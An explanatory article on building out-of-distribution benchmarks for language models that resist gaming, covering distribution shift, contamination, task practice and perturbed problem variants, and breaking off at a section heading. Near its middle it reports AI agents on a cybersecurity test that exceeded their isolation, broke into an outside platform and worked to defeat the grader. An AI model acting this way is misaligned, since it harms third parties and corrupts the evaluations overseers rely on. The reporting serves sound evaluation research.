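# Testing language models on unfamiliar problems: how to design benchmarks that resist gaming

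## What counts as an out-of-distribution test for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, write code and work through problems. They measure how well it does these things with benchmarks, which are collections of questions, puzzles, games or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and customers use them to decide what to trust it with.

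A benchmark score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the ability people take it to measure, a property called construct validity. A mathematics benchmark has poor construct validity if a model can do well on it by recalling published solutions. Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability. It can be unintentional, since a developer who trains a model on web text may include the test questions without noticing. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools during a test.

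One defence against gaming is to test a model on problems that differ from its training data in a way that matters for the task. Such a test is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term comes from statistics, where its meaning is clear, but it is much less clear when applied to a modern language model.

### Distributions, shifts and overfitting

Machine learning developers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The program learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between settings, and they keep the test set aside until the end. Each example pairs an input x, such as a product review, with a correct output y, such as "positive" or "negative". The procedure assumes that all the pairs come independently from a single probability distribution P(x, y). If they do, accuracy on the test set is a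 fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from the same source, but not of accuracy on examples from other sources.

A distribution shift is any departure from that assumption:

P_test(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y)

Because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the change can be in the inputs, in the right answers to them, or in both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language software, names these three cases covariate shift, label shift and full shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps its right answer, as when a model trained on reviews of old products has to judge reviews of new ones. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but their right answers change, as when "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A full shift changes both. Terminology varies between papers, and *Learning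 Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the mascara case "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is. Covariate shift is the most useful for testing an ability because the task stays the same.

Suppose developers want a model that can read a program and describe what it will do when it runs. They train it on Python programs and test it on other Python programs. A good score shows that the model can handle Python programs roughly like those it was trained on. A good score on Java programs would be much stronger evidence of the ability they want, because the task includes Java but the training data doesn't. If they wanted a tool only for Python, the Java test would be irrelevant, and a better test would use Python programs written in a different style and for different purposes. The designer has to define the task before deciding how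 different the test should be from the training data.

The same example shows three ways in which a model can overfit, that is, fit something narrower than the task:

- To the sample: the model remembers the Python programs it trained on and fails on fresh ones. An ordinary test set catches this.
- To the distribution: the model copes with any similar Python program and fails on Java. A random split cannot catch this, because the test programs share whatever the training programs have in common.
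- To the benchmark's format: the developers find out that the Java test always uses short programs and multiple-choice answers, and they prepare the model for exactly that. The Java test cannot catch this either.

Developers who keep adjusting a model based on its Java results also end up fitting the test, even if they never look at an item. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) reports both habits among users of VQA-CP, then the standard OOD benchmark for answering questions about images. The common answers in its test set were deliberately different from those in training. Most published methods relied on knowing this, for instance by answering mostly "yes" where the usual training answer was "no", and researchers were choosing between models on the OOD test set itself. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, thinks the problem has since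 grown, because developers with enough money for targeted training data can now optimise for a test distribution from a description of it alone.

### SCAN, an early demonstration

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) showed how much test results can depend on how the data are split between training and testing. They devised SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and used these sets to train and test recurrent neural networks, which were then a leading method for machine translation.

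| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The remaining 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands for other actions | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands for other actions | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

On the random split, training on only 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy on the rest. But the networks could not work out "jump twice" from "jump", "run" and "run twice", as a person can. They may have done worse on "jump" than on "turn left" because JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump", whereas LTURN also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples of a pattern that a rule would have covered. When Lake and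 Baroni added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the other combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection that this merely confirms the textbook principle that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answered that the two sets are quite similar when described by their rules ("x twice" means doing x two times) and differ only in shallower statistics such as word frequency. So whether the "jump" test counts as OOD depends on whether one describes the data by its rules or by those statistics.

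*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed that SCAN necessarily tests for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of words they already knew well, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that follow-up found more evidence of systematic behaviour but reached the same conclusion about recurrent networks as the original study.

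Large language models then solved SCAN from a handful of examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) uses 8 worked examples of splitting a long command into short ones and 14 of turning commands into actions. Russin, Williams and colleagues report in *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, scored 16.7% on one of the harder splits with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting. The prompt, which is part of the harness, caused that gap. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so its commands may have been in the training text of later models. This could not have happened with the networks that Lake and Baroni trained from scratch.

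### Chollet's degrees of generalisation

SCAN separates easy splits from hard ones within a single small task, whereas *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), proposes a scale of generalisation for systems of every kind. At the bottom are systems that do not generalise at all, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position and so never meets anything uncertain. Local generalisation means coping with new examples from a known distribution, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats. SCAN's random split tests no more than this. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier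 ones, and Chollet's example is human beings.

The scale does not specify to whom a situation must be new. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. A developer who knows that a Java test is coming can write rules for Java into the software. The system then succeeds on programs it has never seen, but the developer did the generalising. The VQA-CP methods that reversed the usual answers are a real example of this.

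Chollet also argues against using skill to measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task with built-in knowledge (priors) or unlimited training data (experience). A lookup table with a stored response for every situation would perform perfectly without any understanding. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. By this definition, if two systems score equally on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less preparation is more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, takes the definition to mean that an intelligent system can adapt to new problems its developers did not anticipate.

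*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring skill at that kind of puzzle. Designers have good reason to take this seriously. But neither objection undermines Chollet's observation that enough preparation can produce skill, so nobody can interpret a score without some idea of the preparation behind it.

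### Why the notion is hard to apply to language models

Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks were trained on, but outsiders rarely know nearly as much about a commercial language model's training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that training and test data differ. Often the researchers had no way to check. One of the review's examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, some meant to measure generalisation. The training data of the models tested on it were not public.

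Disclosing the training data would not remove the difficulty, because the data are so broad. A traditional OOD test presents a category that is absent from the training set, such as a new kind of animal. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, abandons this approach, arguing that nobody can list the categories in data gathered from the open web. It also treats OOD as relative to a particular model. An item may be new to one model but familiar to another trained on different text, or to a later version of the same model.

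Researchers can avoid this by working on a small scale. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typing errors. It then added typing errors to the test inputs, one per affected word, and varied the share of words affected. The test inputs therefore differ from the training data by a known amount, but the finding concerns a small model trained on a very narrow range of text.

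When nobody can measure the shift between training and test data, designers rely on judgement, which can mislead them. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers over 700 materials science tasks whose test materials had a chemistry or structural symmetry missing from the training data. In most of these tasks, the test data still lay in regions that the training data covered well, so the models only had to interpolate. On the tasks where the test data lay mainly outside those regions, more training data helped little or did harm. Language is a different field, but a test designer who assumes a problem must be new because no one has written about it is using the same kind of rule of thumb.

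Even a sound OOD result doesn't reveal much about how a model will do on other OOD tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models from the OLMo2 and OPT families on several OOD test sets throughout fine-tuning. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found that whether results on two test sets were positively or negatively correlated depended strongly on the model. This fits shash42's suggestion that generalisation is a continuous spectrum, but it also suggests that a single measure of distance from the training data is too simple, because a test can be far from that data in one respect and close in another.

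### Do new combinations of known parts count?

Almost every test item consists of parts that appeared in a language model's training data, such as words, numbers and operations. Counting every new combination of these parts as novel would make most ordinary sentences out-of-distribution, since most sentences occur only once even in a large corpus, while counting no combination as novel would leave hardly any out-of-distribution items.

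*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts new combinations of familiar skills as out-of-distribution (OOD). This mathematics benchmark has three kinds of OOD problem. Exploratory problems are harder instances of a known type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an octagon. Compositional problems combine two skills learned separately, and transformative problems require a new method because the familiar one fails. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) on about a thousand problems for each setting. In the compositional setting, the model improved on each skill by itself, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. This suggests that combining skills is harder than using each one separately. Because the model is small and from an earlier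 generation, the result does not show what current systems can do.

One argument against treating new combinations as out-of-distribution is that a model can practise combining. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks. The meanings of words kept changing between tasks, so the model had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples and then combine it with others. On SCAN's "jump" test, its error rate was 0.22%, against 99.27% for a basic version without this practice. On the split with longer action sequences, its error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method succeeds when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the individual test item is unlike the examples given with it. Russin and colleagues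 suggest that ordinary training on huge amounts of text gives language models similar practice. If they are right, a new combination may be routine for such a model even when nobody has written it down before.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) draws a different line, holding that recombining known moves differs in kind from inventing a new sort of object. Gangloff's example of such invention is Galois, who explained which equations have solutions in radicals by attaching a group of permutations to each one. He also discusses the opposing view, that recombination with enough computing power and better search might reach such inventions too, and calls his own position a bet that could lose. He concedes that every new definition is built from existing pieces, and that the mark of a new concept,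 that it is short and opens up further results, shows only in retrospect. This makes his distinction hard to build a test on, because a benchmark has to be scored long before those further results arrive.

The experiments give more support to treating combination as a separate grade. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they fully solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills in unseen ways, but almost none that involved qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar but weaker contrast. Training on combined tasks still helped when the structure of the problems changed, but it helped only modestly when they required unseen skills. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses four grades of increasing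 novelty: familiar problems, new compositions of trained operations, problems where some operations are new, and problems where all of them are new.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) distinguishes problems larger than those in training from new combinations at a familiar size. A model can do well on one kind and fail on the other. Lake and Baroni's transformer nearly solved SCAN's "jump" test but failed the length test completely. A designer who calls a benchmark OOD should therefore state which kind of generalization its items require and report the scores for each kind separately.

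## How can a score rise when the ability does not?

A test score can mislead even when the designer has stated exactly which kind of generalisation the test requires, because a model may get the items right some other way. The table lists the main ways, starting with those closest to the literal test items. The right-hand column concerns the most common check for gaming, which is to write new items in the same style and see whether the score drops.

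| How the score rises | Would fresh items in the same style expose it? |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the test items | Yes |
| It trained on paraphrases of them | Only in part, since fresh items may become easier too |
| It practised the same type of task | Usually not |
| Its developers knew the recipe for the test | Not if the fresh items follow the same recipe |
| It looked up the answers during the test | Yes, if it cannot find the new answers anywhere |
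| It interfered with the grader | No |

### Memorised items

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data or in what it can look up during the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in a training dataset for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. The Olmo team, which had reported results on ZebraLogic, has since fixed the error.

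A simple calculation shows how much contamination can add to a score. Suppose a model effectively knows a share f of the items and gets those right at rate r. On the remaining items its success rate is a, its true ability. Then:

score = f·r + (1 − f)·a

Suppose a fraction f = 0.2 of the test items leaked into the training data, and the model answers r = 0.95 of those correctly but only a = 0.5 of the rest. Its score is 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59, which is 9 points too high. The excess is f·(r − a), so it shrinks as the model gets better at the items that didn't leak. If a were 0.9, the same contamination would add only one point, so a small excess is poor evidence that the training data were clean.

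To measure the excess, researchers need to estimate a from items the model cannot have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports such an estimate for GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, paid human annotators about $180,000 to write and check new problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems, which the researchers named GSM1k and kept private.

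A lower score on new items means little if the new items are harder, so the researchers checked this in three ways:

- People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two old models, trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

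Some newer models did noticeably worse on GSM1k:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k-instruct | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |

With about 1,200 problems, a gap of two or three points for a single model could be chance. The pattern across model families is stronger evidence. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps could do the task to some extent. Phi-2, for example, dropped about six points but still solved half of the new problems.

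The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also fits this explanation, since the excess is nearly zero when a is close to r.

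They also tested whether memorisation explained the gaps. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they calculated how probable each model found the GSM8K test set, per character:

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters and each xᵢ is the next piece of text. Models that assigned the test set a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability but had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Memorised items therefore explain only part of the gaps. The researchers suspect that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark, or had used GSM8K scores to choose which version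 of a model to release.

### Paraphrased items

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for long runs of matching words or characters, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn everything it needs to solve a particular test item. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (used in the later stages of training) and 1% of its pretraining data (the much larger body of text used in the first stage). They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for about 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

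Those percentages depend on a broad definition. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Almost any large collection of code will contain such a function, and a human programmer would have seen the exercise too.

The training experiments are better evidence of an effect on scores. The researchers split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half with worked reasoning from a stronger model, and tested it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. When semantic duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems gave almost no gain.

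Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the researchers call the effect shallow generalisation. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers also found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrases can inflate a score, but not that they inflated Olmo's own MuSR result.

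It does show a weakness in the simple formula, because the success rate a on "unknown" items can also rise without any wider improvement in reasoning. A set of fresh items in the same style, such as GSM1k, would not expose that part of the gain.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs only the models' answers. One copy of a model, the router, reads a question and passes it to another copy, the worker, which answers without seeing the original. In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, between one and nine routers each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together. Song, Yan and colleagues argue that a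 model with no memory of the benchmark should not do better in the noisy condition than in the clean one.

Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from one public benchmark and found that models often scored higher in the noisy condition than in the clean one. Five models beat their clean score with one noisy router, and 10 did with eight. On average, noise lowered scores by about 3 points with one router and raised them by about 5 with nine. Models differed widely. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its clean score in all nine settings, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one. The researchers conclude that the fragments of a question, once combined, can cause a model to recall the benchmark.

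The experiment cannot exclude a simpler explanation. Nine routers give the worker nine readings of a question, each by a capable model, and several readings may help even when the question is new. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the audit on newly written questions and compare nine noisy routers with nine clean ones. The sample is also small, and chance alone can move a score on 100 questions by several points. For now, the audit is more useful for identifying scores to investigate than for measuring contamination.

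### Practice on the same type of task

A model can score higher because it has trained on many similar exercises, even if its training data contain no test items, paraphrased or otherwise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers do it when they add question-and-answer material to the pretraining data, or when they try different mixtures of text and keep the one with the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which compares pretraining documents with benchmark questions and answers. Developers can also generate practice material in bulk, such as synthetic puzzles that resemble those in ARC.

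Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

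The researchers then gave every model the same practice before the test. The practice for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also recreated the original lead by giving the practice to only some of the older models, then removed it by training all of them further.

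Another experiment makes memorised items an unlikely explanation for the MMLU result. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. In the usual version, researchers don't show the model the possible answers, but calculate which one it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage on this version, but led by 12 points on the same questions when researchers listed the options, as MMLU does. Hiding the options in MMLU reduced their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. So the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

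The remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it, a method called train-before-test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried it with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. To see whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order, they used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of pairs to about 88%. The ranking after practice shows which model has the most potential for someone who plans to train it further, but the ordinary score remains the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model as it is.

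Train-before-test requires permission to train the models, which outsiders often lack for commercial ones. It also requires suitable practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice dataset.

Their alternative first trains the model by reinforcement learning on only one question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, rewarding it whenever its response to a question matches the one it gives most often. Because this method uses the test questions, the researchers checked for overfitting by training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

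Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After equal practice the gap almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. The researchers take this to mean that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because rewarding a model for consistent answers to mathematics problems could improve its mathematics as well as its grasp of the format. In that case, the original model caught up by learning what the others had learned earlier.

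### Is practice gaming or learning?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as good training. Similarly, someone who needs a model for a particular job has no reason to mind that it has practised that job. Song and colleagues are more critical of benchmarks, but they also accept that answering correctly in a fixed format is a useful ability, because many real applications require it.

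The case for calling it gaming is that people read an MMLU score as a sign of how much a model knows, but practice with lettered options raises the score without adding knowledge. The MuSR experiment raises the same concern, since a gain of 20 points on one benchmark came with no visible gain on a related one.

Whether practising for a test counts as learning or gaming depends on the claim that the score has to support. If the claim is that a model can solve school arithmetic problems, practising them is learning, and the newer models in the GSM8K comparison really were better at them as released. But practice at choosing between options is gaming when the score is supposed to show that a model knows a lot about law or medicine, whether or not the developer intended it. A designer can check whether a score reflects the claimed ability by testing that ability in another form, as the researchers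 did when they hid the answer options in MMLU.

A designer can also choose tasks that developers have little reason to practise. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 programming problems in five deliberately awkward languages with almost no commercial use. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five languages. These languages are hard to write as well as rare, so the gap does not reflect unfamiliarity alone. If companies begin to compete on such a benchmark, developers will have a reason to practise its tasks.

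### Knowledge of how the test was built

Developers can also exploit how a test is built, even if they have never seen an item. For example, some methods for VQA-CP, the benchmark of questions about images, relied on its reversed answers.

If the answer to a type of question is "no" 80% of the time in training and "yes" 80% of the time in the test, a model that has learned only to say "no" will score 20%. If its developer knows about the reversal and makes it always say "yes", it will score 80% without using the images. The real methods were more elaborate, but Teney and colleagues showed that on certain question types, a method that generated answers at random beat the best published results.

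This matters for out-of-distribution tests in general, because developers can prepare for a known shift. If a designer always makes a test harder in the same way, or always reverses the same pattern, developers can build that rule into their models.

Developers also learn about a test from its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when AI agents take shortcuts, lists repeated use of the same held-out test among the ways test information reaches a model. Choosing the best of many submissions has a similar effect.

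### Answers looked up during the test

A model with a web browser or other tools may find answers during the test. Cleaning the training data does not prevent this, and neither does choosing a model whose training ended before the benchmark appeared. In the formula, f becomes the share of items whose answers the model can find, and r may be close to 1.

Looking things up is part of a research assistant's job, so a test of that job should allow it. A score meant to reflect reasoning is misleading, though, if the model copied a published solution. Designers can reduce this risk by switching off web access, as Sharma and Chopra did. But agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, sometimes go beyond the access they were meant to have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) draws this lesson from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke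 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Agents that interfere with the grader

An agent may also try to make the grader record a pass that it has not earned. This seems to have been the main aim in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. They set out their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

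Faults in the test contributed. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so no honest attempt could pass. The agents also believed that the scorer would check their methods and reject improper ones, so they spent much of their effort trying to defeat that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented one.

The conclusion about motives rests on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and the records did not cover all of the activity. Still, the incident shows that wrong or impossible items can add noise to a score and also give an agent a reason to work on the grader instead of the task. Such items can also help a designer who knows which they are, because any pass on an impossible task must have come from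 something other than the ability being tested.

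## What do altered versions of familiar problems reveal?

New questions in the style of an old benchmark expose memorised answers, but they usually don't show whether a model has practised the same type of task. A designer can learn more by changing one thing in a known problem and keeping the rest fixed. If a model solves the original but fails the altered version, or variant, the change is a clue to what the model's success depended on.

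The table makes several changes to one problem, simplified from a question that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues use in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024).

| Change | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maria's phone company charges 6 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes of a call and 5 cents a minute after that. What does a 60-minute call cost? | 310 cents |
| New names | The same, with Omar for Maria and pence for cents | 310 pence |
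| New scenario | A pump fills an empty tank at 6 litres a minute for 10 minutes, then at 5 litres a minute. How much water is in the tank after 60 minutes? | 310 litres |
| New numbers | The original, with 8 cents for the first 20 minutes, 3 cents after that, and a 50-minute call | 250 cents |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus "The line was noisy for 5 of the minutes" | 310 cents |
| Extra step | The original, plus "After 25 minutes the price drops to 3 cents" | 240 cents |
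| Replaced rule | The original, but all numbers are in base 9 | 340 in base 9 |

In base 9 the columns are worth 1, 9 and 81, so "10" means nine and "60" means fifty-four. Nine minutes at 6 cents and 45 minutes at 5 cents come to 279 cents, which is 3 × 81 + 4 × 9, or 340 in base 9.

A model that had memorised the answer "310" would also get the versions with new names and a new scenario right. New numbers rule that out, but a model could still succeed by repeating a memorised series of operations. The extra step rules out that exact series, and the irrelevant detail rules out using every number in the question. In the last row, the usual routine gives 310, which is wrong, so the model has to adapt the routine.

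### New names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in questions from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, but keeps the steps of the solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks. Each blank has a permitted range, and the numbers must meet conditions, such as giving a whole-number answer. The researchers filled in every template 50 times to produce 50 versions of the 100-question test. They kept the numbers close to those in GSM8K so that the arithmetic would not become much harder.

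For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. This is what one would expect if some models had seen the original questions in training, though GPT-4o's and Llama3-8B's scores barely fell. Every model took the same 100 original questions, so the higher scores could also have arisen because those questions were slightly easier than the new ones.

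Chance alone could produce the spread in scores between versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also took as a sign of fragile reasoning. The spread was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread therefore shows that the models were unreliable, but not that particular names or numbers confused them.

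Adding irrelevant details lowered scores the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell for every model, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant detail often didn't help.

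Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. A narrower explanation is that school questions rarely contain useless numbers, so a model learns to use every number it is given. Pupils may learn the same habit, and testing some on both versions would show how unusual the mistake is. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Sharma and Chopra note that a Gemini system has since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

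### New wording, same answer

*ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer to each problem fixed and changes the text around it. One original problem states that log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10 and asks for xy. In the variant, x and y are the growth rates of two plant species, but the equation still appears and the answer is still 25. Language models rewrote each problem part by part and checked the result. *ThinkBench* also includes three disturbed versions of each problem, with typing errors or irrelevant text such as "true is true". In total, it has 2,912 variants of 728 problems from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils.

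A model that succeeds on these variants does not depend on the exact wording, but it may still be recognising the equation and giving a remembered answer.

The scoring rule makes the drop look larger than it is:

OOD accuracy = ½ · (S + min(A₁, A₂, A₃))

S is 1 if the model solves the version with a new scenario and 0 if it does not, and A₁ to A₃ are scored the same way for the three disturbed versions. Because the rule takes the lowest of A₁ to A₃, failing one disturbed version lowers the score as much as failing all three. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version, however it is worded. It will solve all three disturbed versions 51% of the time, so its expected score is ½ · (0.80 + 0.51), or about 66%, which is 14 points below its 80% solve rate even though the wording had no effect.

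A better use of the data is to compare old exams with a new one. If rewriting makes problems harder by d points, and familiar wording had added m points on exams that leaked into the training data, then:

- drop on old exams = d + m
- drop on a new exam = d

If rewriting makes both sets harder by the same amount, subtracting the second drop from the first gives m. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 74.2% to 65.9% on the 1983–2023 AIME questions, and from 50.0% to 48.4% on the 2024 exam, which took place after the model's training data ended. The estimate of m is therefore 8.3 − 1.6 = 6.7 percentage points. Most other models also lost more on the old exams. The estimate is rough because the 2024 exam has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

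Huang and colleagues also checked two other explanations. Median human scores were about the same in 2024 as in earlier years, so the new exam was not unusually hard. Three undergraduates reviewed all the 2024 variants and found that the answers were still correct.

### An uncommon or replaced rule

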